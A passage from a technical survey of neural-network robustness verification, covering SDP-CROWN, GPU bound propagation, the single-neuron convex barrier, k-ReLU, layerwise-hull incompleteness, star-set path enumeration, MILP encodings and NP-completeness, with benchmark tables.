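Replacing the rectangle with the parallelogram improves the bound only if the coefficients can change too. If they stay fixed at 0.5 and 1, the constant has to cover the difference ReLU(a) − 0.5·a = |a|/2. The parallelogram still contains points with a = −1 and a = 1, so the constant has to stay at 0.5. If the coefficients can change, the constant function 1 lies above ReLU(a) + b on the whole parallelogram and gives the exact bound. This function is not a valid upper bound on the rectangle, where 1.5 remains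 the best possible result even with different coefficients.

### Euclidean perturbations

Geometric loss can be much larger when X is a Euclidean ball. An attacker may then change every pixel, but the square root of the sum of the squared changes must not exceed a radius ρ. In n dimensions, the smallest box around this ball has corners at distance √n·ρ from the centre.

Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, illustrate the effect with two ReLUs whose pre-activations z1 and z2 fill a disc of radius 1. Adding the two chords gives

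ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 + 1.

The constant must be at least (|z1| + |z2|)/2 everywhere in the region. This expression reaches 1 at the corners of the square but is at most about 0.71 on the disc. Lowering the constant to 0.71 reduces the upper bound from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the true maximum. For n neurons, the constant falls from n/2 to √n/2, so the possible gain grows with the size of the layer.

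Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, can exploit such relations because it tracks products of pairs of neurons. It takes roughly cubic time, however, and Chiu and colleagues consider it impractical above about 10,000 neurons. They use it only to derive a formula for the constant. For a weighted sum w·ReLU(z) over a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ, and any coefficients g, the formula is

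w·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½·(t·(ρ² − |ẑ|²) + |φ|²/t),
with φᵢ = min(wᵢ − gᵢ − t·ẑᵢ, gᵢ + t·ẑᵢ, 0).

This holds for every t > 0. The coefficients g come from α-CROWN, and t is the only new parameter for the layer, so gradient ascent can optimise it together with the slopes. In the disc example, both weights are −1 and both coefficients are −0.5. The best t and the resulting constant are both about 0.71. Chiu and colleagues prove that the constant is the best possible for given coefficients when the ball is centred at 0. For other centres, they rely on experiments.

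The largest network tested, ConvLarge, classifies CIFAR-10 images and has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the tool proves robust. With ρ = 8/255 and 200 test images, α-CROWN reached 2.5% in an average of 47 seconds, and SDP-CROWN reached 63.5% in an average of 73 seconds. β-CROWN, the method from *Beta-CROWN* (2021) that adds case splits to linear bounds, reached only 5%. Attacks showed that no tool could exceed 72.5%.

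This is a large improvement, but the networks suit the method. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all of them to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how far the output can move for a given change in the input. Even the crude method of multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, which takes about a second, verified 47.5% of the images on ConvLarge. SDP-CROWN is also less precise than full semidefinite programming where the full method is feasible. On a small MNIST network, the full method verified 53% of the images in about 0.3 hours each, while SDP-CROWN verified 32.5% in 2.5 seconds each.

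SDP-CROWN loses much of its precision on networks without this special training. It encloses the pre-activations in an ellipsoid whose axes align with the neuron axes, but a weight matrix usually rotates and stretches its input ellipsoid. Enclosing the result in an axis-aligned ellipsoid can add a lot of empty space in directions where the true set is narrow. SDP-CROWN also takes its coefficients from α-CROWN, which can cause the functional loss seen with the parallelogram above.

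The affine-image version addresses both problems. It keeps the exact image of the previous layer's ellipsoid under the weight matrix and optimises the coefficients freely. Working with this image exactly would require checking at every step that a large matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues replace this check with a stricter one that needs less computation. It compares each diagonal entry with a weighted sum of the other entries in its row. For convolutional layers, most of these other entries are 0, and the GPU code skips them.

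The table shows verified accuracy in per cent. Only ConvLarge had the special training. The last column gives the limit set by attacks.

| Network and radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with case splits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, 8/255 | 2.5 | 63.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| MNIST CNN-small NOR, 0.15 | 3 | 42 | 69 | 86.5 | 98 |
| MNIST CNN-small ADV, 0.25 | 0 | 33 | 90.5 | 96.5 | 98.5 |
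| CIFAR-10 CNN-small NOR, 8/255 | 5 | 34.5 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5 | 9 | 39.5 | 49 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 | 42 | 53 |

On the five networks without special training, the new method without case splits gains between 17 and 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier tool. It takes between 4 and 25 seconds per image on average, compared with about 8 for SDP-CROWN. These experiments used the affine image only for the first layer, where it represents the pre-activations exactly. In a separate comparison of average bounds on networks without special training, freeing the coefficients tightened the bounds, and adding the affine image tightened them further. The method also extends to boxes, but the experiments cover only Euclidean balls, so they do not show how much it would gain on the more common pixel-by-pixel perturbations.

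### Bound propagation on GPUs

Bound propagation suits GPUs because the neurons in a layer don't depend on one another. A GPU can substitute backwards for all of them at once by multiplying matrices of coefficients. In a convolutional network, most of these coefficients are 0. For example, if two successive one-dimensional convolutions each take three neighbouring values as input, an output of the second depends on only five inputs to the first. A fast implementation has to track which coefficients can be nonzero and choose how to store them.

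Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues observe that this bookkeeping depends on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the set X. Existing tools nevertheless repeat it in every analysis, and the GPU is often idle while the CPU determines the next operation. Their system, Scepter, does the bookkeeping once for each architecture and compiles a program that contains mainly the numerical work. This program can be reused for other weights and input sets.

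Scepter ran DeepPoly on GPUs 5.7 times as fast as the library auto_LiRPA and 6.6 times as fast as GPUPoly, a hand-written implementation, on networks that both tools in each comparison could finish. Neuton, the more general system Scepter builds on, needed 2.6 times as much memory. Scepter's lower memory use allowed it to finish ResNet50, an image classifier with 2.94 million neurons, and the network with 13.6 million neurons mentioned earlier. The other DeepPoly implementations in the comparison finished neither, and the largest network that any of them completed had about 968,000 neurons.

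Apart from rounding, the compiled program computes the same bounds as the general one, so it does not make DeepPoly more precise. Its speed can still allow more proofs if the analyser splits the input set into smaller regions and analyses each separately, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues did for image rotations. With a limit of 25 seconds per property, splitting with Scepter proved 68 properties that timed out when splitting with auto_LiRPA.

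## What convexity itself loses

A convex analysis can lose precision for two reasons. First, it may use a larger convex set than it needs, in which case a tighter convex shape improves the bound. In the first example network, for instance, convex polyhedra lower the upper bound from 1.5 to the exact maximum of 1. Second, even the smallest convex set containing the reachable values sometimes includes points that no input reaches. Any convex set that contains the reachable values must also include these points, and they can loosen the bound later in the network.

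### The single-neuron barrier

The triangle is the smallest convex set around the graph of one ReLU, so it limits every analysis that encloses each ReLU separately. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, measured how tight such an analysis can get. Their framework covers boxes, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN. Its most precise member solves the linear program over all the triangles, once for each bound l and u in the network, then once for each competing label. α-CROWN cannot give tighter bounds, because every slope it tries comes from the same triangles. Some verifiers instead take the Lagrangian dual of the original problem without first relaxing the ReLUs, but Salman and colleagues proved that this leads to the same bound.

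Solving all the linear programs took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. The experiments measured, among other quantities, the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as given or after some permitted change. A verifier bounds this error from above by counting the images it cannot prove robust. The table shows results in per cent for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The second column comes from an exact solver with a one-hour time limit and shows a range where the solver ran out of time.

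| Training and permitted change per pixel | True robust error | Bound from the linear programs | Bound from back-substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.02 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Normal, 0.03 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Against attacks, 0.1 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| For easy proofs, 0.1 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| For easy proofs, 0.3 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |

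The first row is the most informative of the first three because its true error is known to within a few points. In that row, the linear programs close 35% to 40% of the gap between the back-substitution result and the true error, and the triangles themselves account for the rest. On the networks trained for easy proofs, the linear programs come close to the exact answer, so the barrier depends on how the network was trained. But training for easy proofs can reduce accuracy, and the network in the last row misclassifies 39% of unmodified images.

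A second experiment measured the largest change per pixel that each method could prove harmless on ten images per dataset. For MNIST networks trained normally or against attacks, that change was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest harmful change an attack could find. Some of the gap may exist because the attack can miss smaller harmful changes.

Baader and colleagues proved a theoretical version of the barrier. Triangles cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs, so rearranging the neurons of the first example network would not help.

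### Relaxing several neurons together

Salman and colleagues attribute the barrier partly to relaxing each ReLU over an interval, which ignores how the pre-activations in a layer vary together. Also in 2019, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced k-ReLU in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*. It encloses k unstable ReLUs of one layer jointly.

k-ReLU first bounds every sum of the k pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 inequalities, and for k = 2 they are the eight octagon constraints. It then cuts the resulting polytope into up to 2^k pieces, one for each activation pattern of the group. On each piece the ReLU outputs are linear functions of the pre-activations. The convex hull of all the pieces, with the outputs included, gives new inequalities that a linear program can use alongside the triangles.

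The sum ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) from the previous section shows the effect. With both inputs between −1 and 1, the exact maximum is 2, but back-substitution gives 3. Write s and t for the two pre-activations and y1 and y2 for the two outputs. Each pre-activation can reach 2, but not at the same time, because |s| + |t| never exceeds 2. The joint hull turns this fact into the inequality

y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (s + t)/2 = 1 + x1,

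and the right-hand side is at most 2, so the bound is exact.

On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, Singh and colleagues computed a box containing all possible outputs for one input region. Its volume was 4.5·10^14 when they relaxed neurons one at a time, 5.1·10^7 when they relaxed them jointly in pairs, and 3.0·10^5 in triples. The box has ten dimensions, one per output, so the total reduction by a factor of 1.5 billion made each output's interval about eight times narrower on average.

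The kPoly verifier, which combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly, proved 506 of 950 robustness properties on this network, compared with 259 for DeepPoly alone. Part of this gain comes from an exact integer encoding that kPoly also used to refine the second ReLU layer. In a cleaner comparison on a small convolutional network, where only k changed, kPoly proved 20 of 100 properties with single neurons and 35 with groups. Randomly chosen groups still gave 34, so the grouping rule hardly mattered there. On a residual network with more than 100,000 neurons, trained to make proofs easy, kPoly proved 245 properties and DeepPoly 243, which fits the pattern in the table above.

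The number of pieces doubles with each added neuron, and computing each hull can take time exponential in k. Singh and colleagues therefore compute the joint hull only for groups of two or three neurons. For a group of five, they combine the inequalities from all ten triples. The result is less precise than the joint hull of all five but needs much less computation.

### Keeping the stable inputs

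k-ReLU does not improve the bound of 1.5 in the first example network, however large k is. As Mao and colleagues point out, it groups only unstable neurons, and c = ReLU(a) is the only one. The joint hull of one neuron is the triangle, so the upper bound on c is still 0.5·a + 0.5.

The triangle still misses the relation between a and the stable pre-activation b: when b = 1, a cannot be positive, so c must be 0. Mao and colleagues therefore consider a stronger relaxation, which takes the hull of c together with all the pre-activations in the layer, stable ones included. Over the parallelogram of reachable pairs (a, b), this hull has the upper bounds

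c ≤ 1 − b and c ≤ a + b.

Since d = b, the first inequality gives f = c + d ≤ 1, which is exact. The layer still has only one unstable neuron, so relaxing more ReLUs jointly would not have helped. The same relaxation gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs if the network computes it by repeatedly taking the maximum of two values.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found an explicit formula for a closely related hull. They relax one neuron at a time, but as a function of all the inputs to its affine step, which they assume to fill a box. For y = ReLU(w·x + b), let Lᵢ be the end of the i-th input's interval that makes the pre-activation smallest, and Uᵢ the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at Lᵢ and all others at Uᵢ. If the neuron is unstable,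 the smallest convex set has the usual lower bounds 0 and w·x + b, and the upper bounds

y ≤ Σ_{i∈I} wᵢ·(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h),

one for each set I and further input h such that ℓ(I) is at least 0 but becomes negative when h joins I.

In the first example network, x1 − x2 is smallest at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Moving one input to its value there lowers the pre-activation from 1 to 0, and moving both lowers it to −1. This gives two upper bounds, y ≤ x1 (with I = {1} and h = 2) and y ≤ 1 − x2 (with I = {2} and h = 1). Since a + b = x1 and b = x2, these are the same two inequalities as above. The formula also gives the exact bound for the sum in the k-ReLU example, because adding ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 gives an upper bound of 2. Some losses that seem to require a joint relaxation therefore disappear when each neuron's relaxation is written in terms of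 that neuron's own inputs.

The formula can produce up to about 1.8 million inequalities for a neuron with 20 inputs. An analyser can find the one that gives the tightest upper bound at a candidate solution (x, y) without listing them all. It sorts the inputs by the fraction of the way each xᵢ lies from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, smallest first, and adds them to I in this order until the next one would make ℓ(I) negative. That input becomes h. A faster method than sorting makes the search time proportional to the number of inputs.

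Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this search. FastC2V runs DeepPoly, finds the point at which the bound is attained, replaces each neuron's chord with a violated inequality if there is one, and runs the substitution again. OptC2V starts from the linear program over the triangles and adds violated inequalities in three rounds. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method proved robust. The last column shows how many of those 1,000 images withstood attacks.

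| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Linear programs over triangles | OptC2V | kPoly | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6 × 100 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9 × 200 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V verified more images than the linear programs over triangles on six of the seven networks tested, so it gets past the single-neuron barrier without a solver. On the 9 × 200 network it took 57 seconds per image, while the linear programs took 47 minutes and OptC2V took 58 minutes. DeepPoly took about 6 seconds in the same implementation. kPoly and OptC2V verify similar numbers of images on most of these networks, but kPoly uses relations between the pre-activations of a layer, while OptC2V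 uses each neuron's inputs and assumes that they vary independently. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two.

### Reducing the cost of joint relaxations

The exact convex hull takes the most computation in k-ReLU. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with approximate hulls, which are easier to compute, and extends the approach to any non-linear activation function. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier tools on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a network for autonomous driving within a few minutes.

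Another way to save time is to relax only a few neurons jointly. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, start with DeepPoly bounds and select two or three unstable neurons from one layer. They choose these neurons by adapting a rule that other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases. They then look for inequalities that combine the selected neurons with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. A pair has 4 such combinations of at least two neurons, a triple has 20 and a group of four has 72, so they stop at three. For each combination, they compute the inequality's constant under every activation pattern of the group and keep the weakest, so that the inequality holds for every pattern. They then use the inequalities in linear programs to tighten the bounds of the other neurons.

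Shmuel and Katz added the method to Marabou, a complete verifier that splits into cases when its bounds are too weak. They used it only for the first computation of bounds and kept DeepPoly after each split. With a time limit of just under four hours, Marabou settled 301 of 344 robustness queries, compared with 202 when it used DeepPoly throughout. When they applied the joint relaxation to nearly all unstable neurons, Marabou settled only 94, because computing inequalities took most of the time.

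These results support selecting a few neurons, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 99 additional queries, 65 come from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons. All the networks classify MNIST digits and have at most 800 hidden neurons, and most use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. Shmuel and Katz also compared against their own version that relaxes nearly all neurons, not directly against k-ReLU or PRIMA.

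### A point that no convex set can exclude

A tighter convex shape cannot fix the lower bound of the second example network. Its first layer maps the input (−1, −1) to u = (2, 0) and the input (−1, 1) to u = (0, 2). Any sound convex set contains both points and therefore their midpoint, (1, 1), where f would be 0. No input reaches this midpoint.

The convex hull of the reachable u is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The lower bound on f over this triangle is exactly 0, since f is a sum of ReLU outputs and cannot be negative, but the true minimum is 1. The upper bound of 2 is correct, because f is a convex function of u and takes its largest value at a corner, and the network can reach all three corners. Relaxing each ReLU separately also gives [0, 2], so computing the hull of the whole layer does not improve the bounds.

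This loss occurs when the reachable set after some layer is not convex and the remaining layers attain their minimum or maximum over its convex hull only at points outside the reachable set. As the discussion of polyhedra showed, the second condition cannot hold if the remaining layers are affine. A network with a single hidden layer therefore avoids this loss if the analyser takes the hull of that whole layer at once.

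### The incompleteness theorem

Mao and colleagues turn this example into a theorem about the layerwise hull, which is at least as precise as any other convex analysis that treats one layer at a time, including k-ReLU. For each layer, the layerwise hull takes the convex hull of all input-output pairs over the current set. A linear program then bounds the output using the constraints of all layers together.

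Since the linear program has all the constraints at once, the later layers might seem able to rule out a point such as (1, 1). The argument first shows that they cannot:

1. The constraints for a layer are sound for every point in the set that the layer receives. Each of these points therefore has at least one continuation through the later layers that satisfies all the constraints. Adding later layers never removes a point from an earlier set.
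2. Split the network into a first part f1 and a second part f2. The set after f1 is convex and contains everything f1 can produce, so it contains the convex hull of f1(X). By step 1, all these points remain available to the linear program. The lower bound can therefore be no higher than the minimum of f2 over that hull.
3. For some networks, this minimum is lower than the true one by any amount one likes.

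For step 3, Mao and colleagues reduce the input to a single number t in [−1, 1] and compute u = (ReLU(t + 1), ReLU(t)). As t increases, u moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The second part of the network computes 2T·|u1 − 1| + 2T·|u2 − 0.5| for a constant T > 0. This sum is at least T on the bent path, but the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through (1, 0.5), where the sum is 0. The lower bound is therefore too low by at least T, which can be arbitrarily large. Since t + 1 is never negative, the layer that causes the error has only one unstable neuron.

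Multiplying the output by 1,000 multiplies any error by 1,000, so a large error could merely reflect the choice of units. Mao and colleagues address this with a second construction, in which the computed range is longer than the true one by any chosen factor, a ratio that rescaling the output would not change. They again map the input onto a bent path. The rest of the network approximates a function that is 0 on the path and positive inside its hull. They scale the function so that it reaches 2T in the hull, and approximate it to within 1/2. The true range then has length at most 1, while the computed range has length at least 2T − 1.

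Even with unlimited time to compute the convex hull at each layer, the analysis fails on some networks. The theorem does not follow from the NP-completeness of verification, because that limits polynomial-time methods and computing the layerwise hull can take exponential time.

### Looking at several layers at once

The obvious remedy is to take the convex hull over several consecutive layers at once. For the second example network, treating all the layers as one step gives the convex hull of all pairs (x, f(x)). Every point in this hull is an average of such pairs, so its output lies between the minimum and maximum of f, and the bounds are exact. This works for every network, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues note that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem.

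Mao and colleagues therefore ask whether a fixed fraction of the layers would be enough. In this version, the analysis takes the exact hull over every window of αL consecutive layers (rounded down, but at least one), where L is the depth of the network and α is less than 1. This is still not enough, because inserting layers that do nothing can push the two critical parts of a network apart.

The second example network has five layers if affine and ReLU steps count separately, two up to u and three after it. Inserting seven identity layers directly after u gives a twelve-layer network that computes the same function. With α = 1/2, each window spans six layers, so none contains both a layer that produces u and a layer that uses it. The windows before the identity layers allow every point in the hull of the reachable u, including (1, 1). The identity layers pass this point on unchanged. The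 windows after them do not exclude it, even though no input produces it, so the lower bound is 0 again.

With α = 0.9, the same argument requires 55 identity layers and a total depth of 60. Padding the network from step 3 in this way can make the error arbitrarily large for any α below 1. Mao and colleagues extend the result to sigmoid and tanh networks and checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

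### How far the theorem reaches

For every fraction below 1, some network defeats the analysis, but a window that covers the whole network is always wide enough. The padded networks are also artificial. A verifier could detect and remove the identity layers, and the theorem does not apply to an analysis that first simplifies the network. The theorem's result for the layerwise hull is harder to dismiss, because that construction needs no padding and only a few neurons.

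The theorem also does not apply when the analyser can split the input set into cases or rewrite the network into an equivalent one. Mao and colleagues prove that the layerwise hull can give exact bounds with either technique, so they recommend convex relaxations as one component of a complete verifier.

The theorem also does not establish how often trained networks have this problem, but measurements by Salman and colleagues give a partial answer. The layerwise hull is at least as precise as the linear programs over triangles, so its loss cannot be larger than theirs. On the network trained for easy proofs, convexity itself can therefore account for at most 2.79 percentage points of robust error at a change of 0.1, and at most 0.32 points at 0.3. On the normally trained network, the linear programs overestimate the error by at least 12.93 points at a change of 0.02, but the experiment cannot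 show how much of this a better convex shape would recover. The results of OptC2V and kPoly suggest that it could recover a good deal. On the 9 × 200 network, OptC2V raised the number of proved images from 307 to 528. Attacks failed on 911 images, and the 383 of these that remain unproved may include some that are not robust, some that need a tighter convex shape and some that no layerwise convex analysis can prove.

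## Analysing every path separately

The layerwise hull gives a lower bound of 0 on the second example network because its join adds the point u = (1, 1), which no input reaches. A fully disjunctive analysis keeps both parts of the set at each if-statement instead of joining them, so after the last layer it has one convex polytope for each activation pattern that some input follows. The network is affine along each path, so linear programming can find the exact range of the output on each polytope. The lowest and highest values across all the polytopes are the exact bounds over X, which makes the analysis complete. However, the number of polytopes can double at every unstable neuron.

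### Path enumeration with star sets

Polytopes stored as lists of inequalities suit guards but not affine steps, which require a slow conversion to a list of corners. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use star sets instead, the constrained zonotopes mentioned earlier. With a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vm and a list P of linear inequalities, a star set contains the points

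c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, where α satisfies P.

At the start, the numbers α1, …, αm are the network's inputs and P describes X. The analysis then needs three operations:

- An affine step with matrix W and vector b replaces c with W·c + b and each vi with W·vi. P stays the same.
- A guard adds one inequality to P. Each pre-activation is an affine function of α, so requiring it to be at least 0 is a linear condition on α.
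- The inactive branch sets the neuron's entry to 0 in c and in every vi.

Each operation is exact, so a star contains precisely the values produced by inputs that satisfy P. Since α still stands for the input, the star also links each output to the inputs that produce it.

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, present a faster version of this analysis in a verifier called nnenum. The basic algorithm is as follows:

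1. Put X on a waiting list.
2. Take a set from the list. At the start of a layer, apply the affine step.
3. Use linear programming to find out whether the next pre-activation can be positive on this set, negative, or both.
4. If only one sign is possible, keep the value or set it to 0, and continue with the next neuron.
5. If both are possible, cut the set at 0, set the value to 0 in the negative part, and put both parts on the list.
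6. After the last layer, check whether the set contains a forbidden output. If it does, stop, because some input violates the property. Otherwise, return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Step 3 depends only on the current piece, so a neuron that is unstable on X may be stable on most pieces and cause few cuts.

Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo's *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) describes each polytope by its corners instead of as a star set. Vincent and Schwager's *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) enumerates the regions of the input space one at a time instead of working layer by layer, and can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region.

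### The second example network in six pieces

For the second example network, the first affine step gives the star

(a1, a2) = (−0.5, −0.5) + α1·(−1, −1) + α2·(−1.5, 1.5), with −1 ≤ α1, α2 ≤ 1.

Here α1 and α2 are simply x1 and x2. The pre-activation a1 can have either sign, so the analyser cuts the star. The active part gets the extra inequality α1 + 1.5·α2 ≤ −0.5. The inactive part gets the opposite inequality, and its first coordinate becomes 0:

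(u1, a2) = (0, −0.5) + α1·(0, −1) + α2·(0, 1.5).

On both parts a2 can still have either sign, so two more cuts give four stars. The next layer has four ReLUs, with pre-activations u1 − 1, 1 − u1, u2 − 1 and 1 − u2. If a1 and a2 are both positive, u1 and u2 are at most 1 and all four ReLUs are stable. If both are negative, u1 and u2 are 0 and the ReLUs are also stable. In each of the two remaining stars, either u1 or u2 runs from 0 to 2, so the analyser cuts once at 1. This cut settles both ReLUs that depend on that value, because their pre-activations always have opposite signs.

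| First layer | Further cut | f on this piece | Range of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 > 0, a2 > 0 | none | 3 + 2·x1 | 1 to 2 |
| a1 > 0, a2 < 0 | u1 < 1 | 2.5 + x1 + 1.5·x2 | 1 to 2 |
| a1 > 0, a2 < 0 | u1 > 1 | −0.5 − x1 − 1.5·x2 | 1 to 2 |
| a1 < 0, a2 > 0 | u2 < 1 | 2.5 + x1 − 1.5·x2 | 1 to 2 |
| a1 < 0, a2 > 0 | u2 > 1 | −0.5 − x1 + 1.5·x2 | 1 to 2 |
| a1 < 0, a2 < 0 | none | 2 | 2 |

Five cuts produce six pieces, and the analysis recovers the exact minimum of 1. The six ReLUs have 64 sign patterns, but only six of these patterns, one per piece, hold on a region with an interior. A few others occur on the boundaries between pieces, where the neighbouring formulas agree, so skipping them does not change the result.

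### The same disjunction inside a solver

Path enumeration lists every piece explicitly. A solver can instead represent the two branches of each ReLU as a disjunction and search through the combinations.

One family of such solvers uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for linear arithmetic. The simplest encoding turns each ReLU into the statement "a ≥ 0 and y = a, or a < 0 and y = 0". In the worst case this leads to 2^n linear problems, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that solvers come close to this worst case in practice. Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs that starts from a candidate solution and repairs violated constraints one at a time. It also allows the candidate to violate y = ReLU(a) temporarily. If a is 0.3 and y is 0, for instance, it can raise y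 to 0.3 or lower a to 0. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only occasionally, and many ReLUs never need splitting. The verifier Marabou is a newer, faster version of Reluplex.

The other family uses mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables may take only whole values. Each unstable neuron y = ReLU(a) gets a binary variable q and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ a, y ≤ a + M·(1 − q), y ≤ M·q.

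M is a constant at least as large as |l| and |u|, and the constraints are called "big-M" constraints after it. If q = 1, the second and third constraints give y = a, and the first then requires a ≥ 0. If q = 0, the first and fourth give y = 0, and the second requires a ≤ 0. In each case the other upper bound is too loose to restrict y further. A stable neuron needs no binary variable.

The choice of M affects the speed because solvers usually begin by letting q take fractional values. Combining the last two constraints then gives y ≤ (a + M)/2. In the first example network, where M = 1, this is the chord of the triangle, so the solver starts from the triangle's upper bound of 1.5. Trying q = 0 and q = 1 lowers it to the exact maximum of 1. If l and u differ in absolute value, the line lies above the chord, but using −l in the third constraint and u in the fourth restores the triangle. Good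 bounds from a convex analysis therefore help an exact solver by showing that some neurons are stable and by tightening the constraints on the rest.

### How many paths there are

The usual objection to exact analysis is that n ReLUs have 2^n activation patterns. The standard test for exact methods is the ACAS Xu networks. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses among five advisories. Its designers compressed a 2 GB lookup table into 45 networks that take up 3 MB. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, so it has 2^300, or about 2·10^90, activation patterns.

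But inputs follow only some of the 2^n patterns. With d inputs, each first-layer neuron switches along a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most

R = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Within one region the network is affine up to that point, so the neurons of the next layer also switch along hyperplanes and again produce at most R pieces. For L layers of n neurons, the number of regions is therefore at most R^L. An ACAS Xu layer has R of about 2.4 million, while 2^50 is about 10^15, and the bound for all six layers is about 2·10^38.

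That is still far too many to enumerate, but for a fixed number of inputs and layers the bound grows only polynomially with the width. This advantage disappears when the network has at least as many inputs as neurons per layer, because R is then 2^n. Image classifiers have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so for them the bound is often no better than 2^n.

The measured numbers are much smaller. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a small network whose four ReLUs allow 16 activation patterns, but which has only six affine pieces on a square of inputs. Tran and colleagues found 421 final stars for a property of one ACAS Xu network, and Bak and colleagues counted 338,600 paths for another property and network. But the number depends heavily on the size of X. Property 7 covers the entire input space, and nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before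 it found a violation.

*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) surveys the geometry of these pieces in more detail. In practice, the number of neurons alone is a poor predictor of how long verification takes.

### What NP-completeness rules out

Verification is hard in general, even though particular networks may have few paths. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input violates the property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the activation pattern of a violating input, a linear program can find such an input.

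A reduction from 3-SAT shows why the problem is hard. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause in a list hold, where each clause has three parts. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable and one neuron for each clause. For the clause "x1 or not x2 or x3", the neuron is ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3). On inputs of 0 and 1, it equals 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. The network's output is the sum of these neurons plus a term 1/2 − |xi − 1/2| for each variable. This term takes two ReLUs and equals 0 only at xi = 0 and xi = 1, so an input in between cannot give an output of 0. The output is never negative, and it reaches 0 for some input exactly when some choice satisfies every clause. A verifier that can always decide whether the output stays above 0 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

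This network has only one hidden layer, so hard cases do not require depth. The convex hull of that layer would give exact bounds, but part of the difficulty then lies in computing the hull.

NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP, but it does not imply that the running time must be exponential in the number of neurons. Such claims relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The construction uses two ReLUs for each variable and one for each clause, so under the hypothesis every complete verifier would have needed time exponential in the number of ReLUs on some networks. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported in "The Exponential Time Refutation" on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are therefore no longer supported, but NP-completeness still holds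 because its proof did not depend on it.

The refutation does not by itself provide a faster verifier. Using a fast 3-SAT algorithm would require translating the network into clauses, including the arithmetic of the linear programs. The resulting formula may have far more variables than the network has ReLUs, and a running time subexponential in the number of variables can still exceed 2^n.

### Results on ACAS Xu

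Tran and colleagues tested 17 combinations of a network and a property that holds for it. Their exact analysis proved all 17. Of their three convex analyses, zonotopes proved 5, their own implementation of the DeepPoly domain proved 6, and a single star that keeps all three sides of each triangle proved 14.

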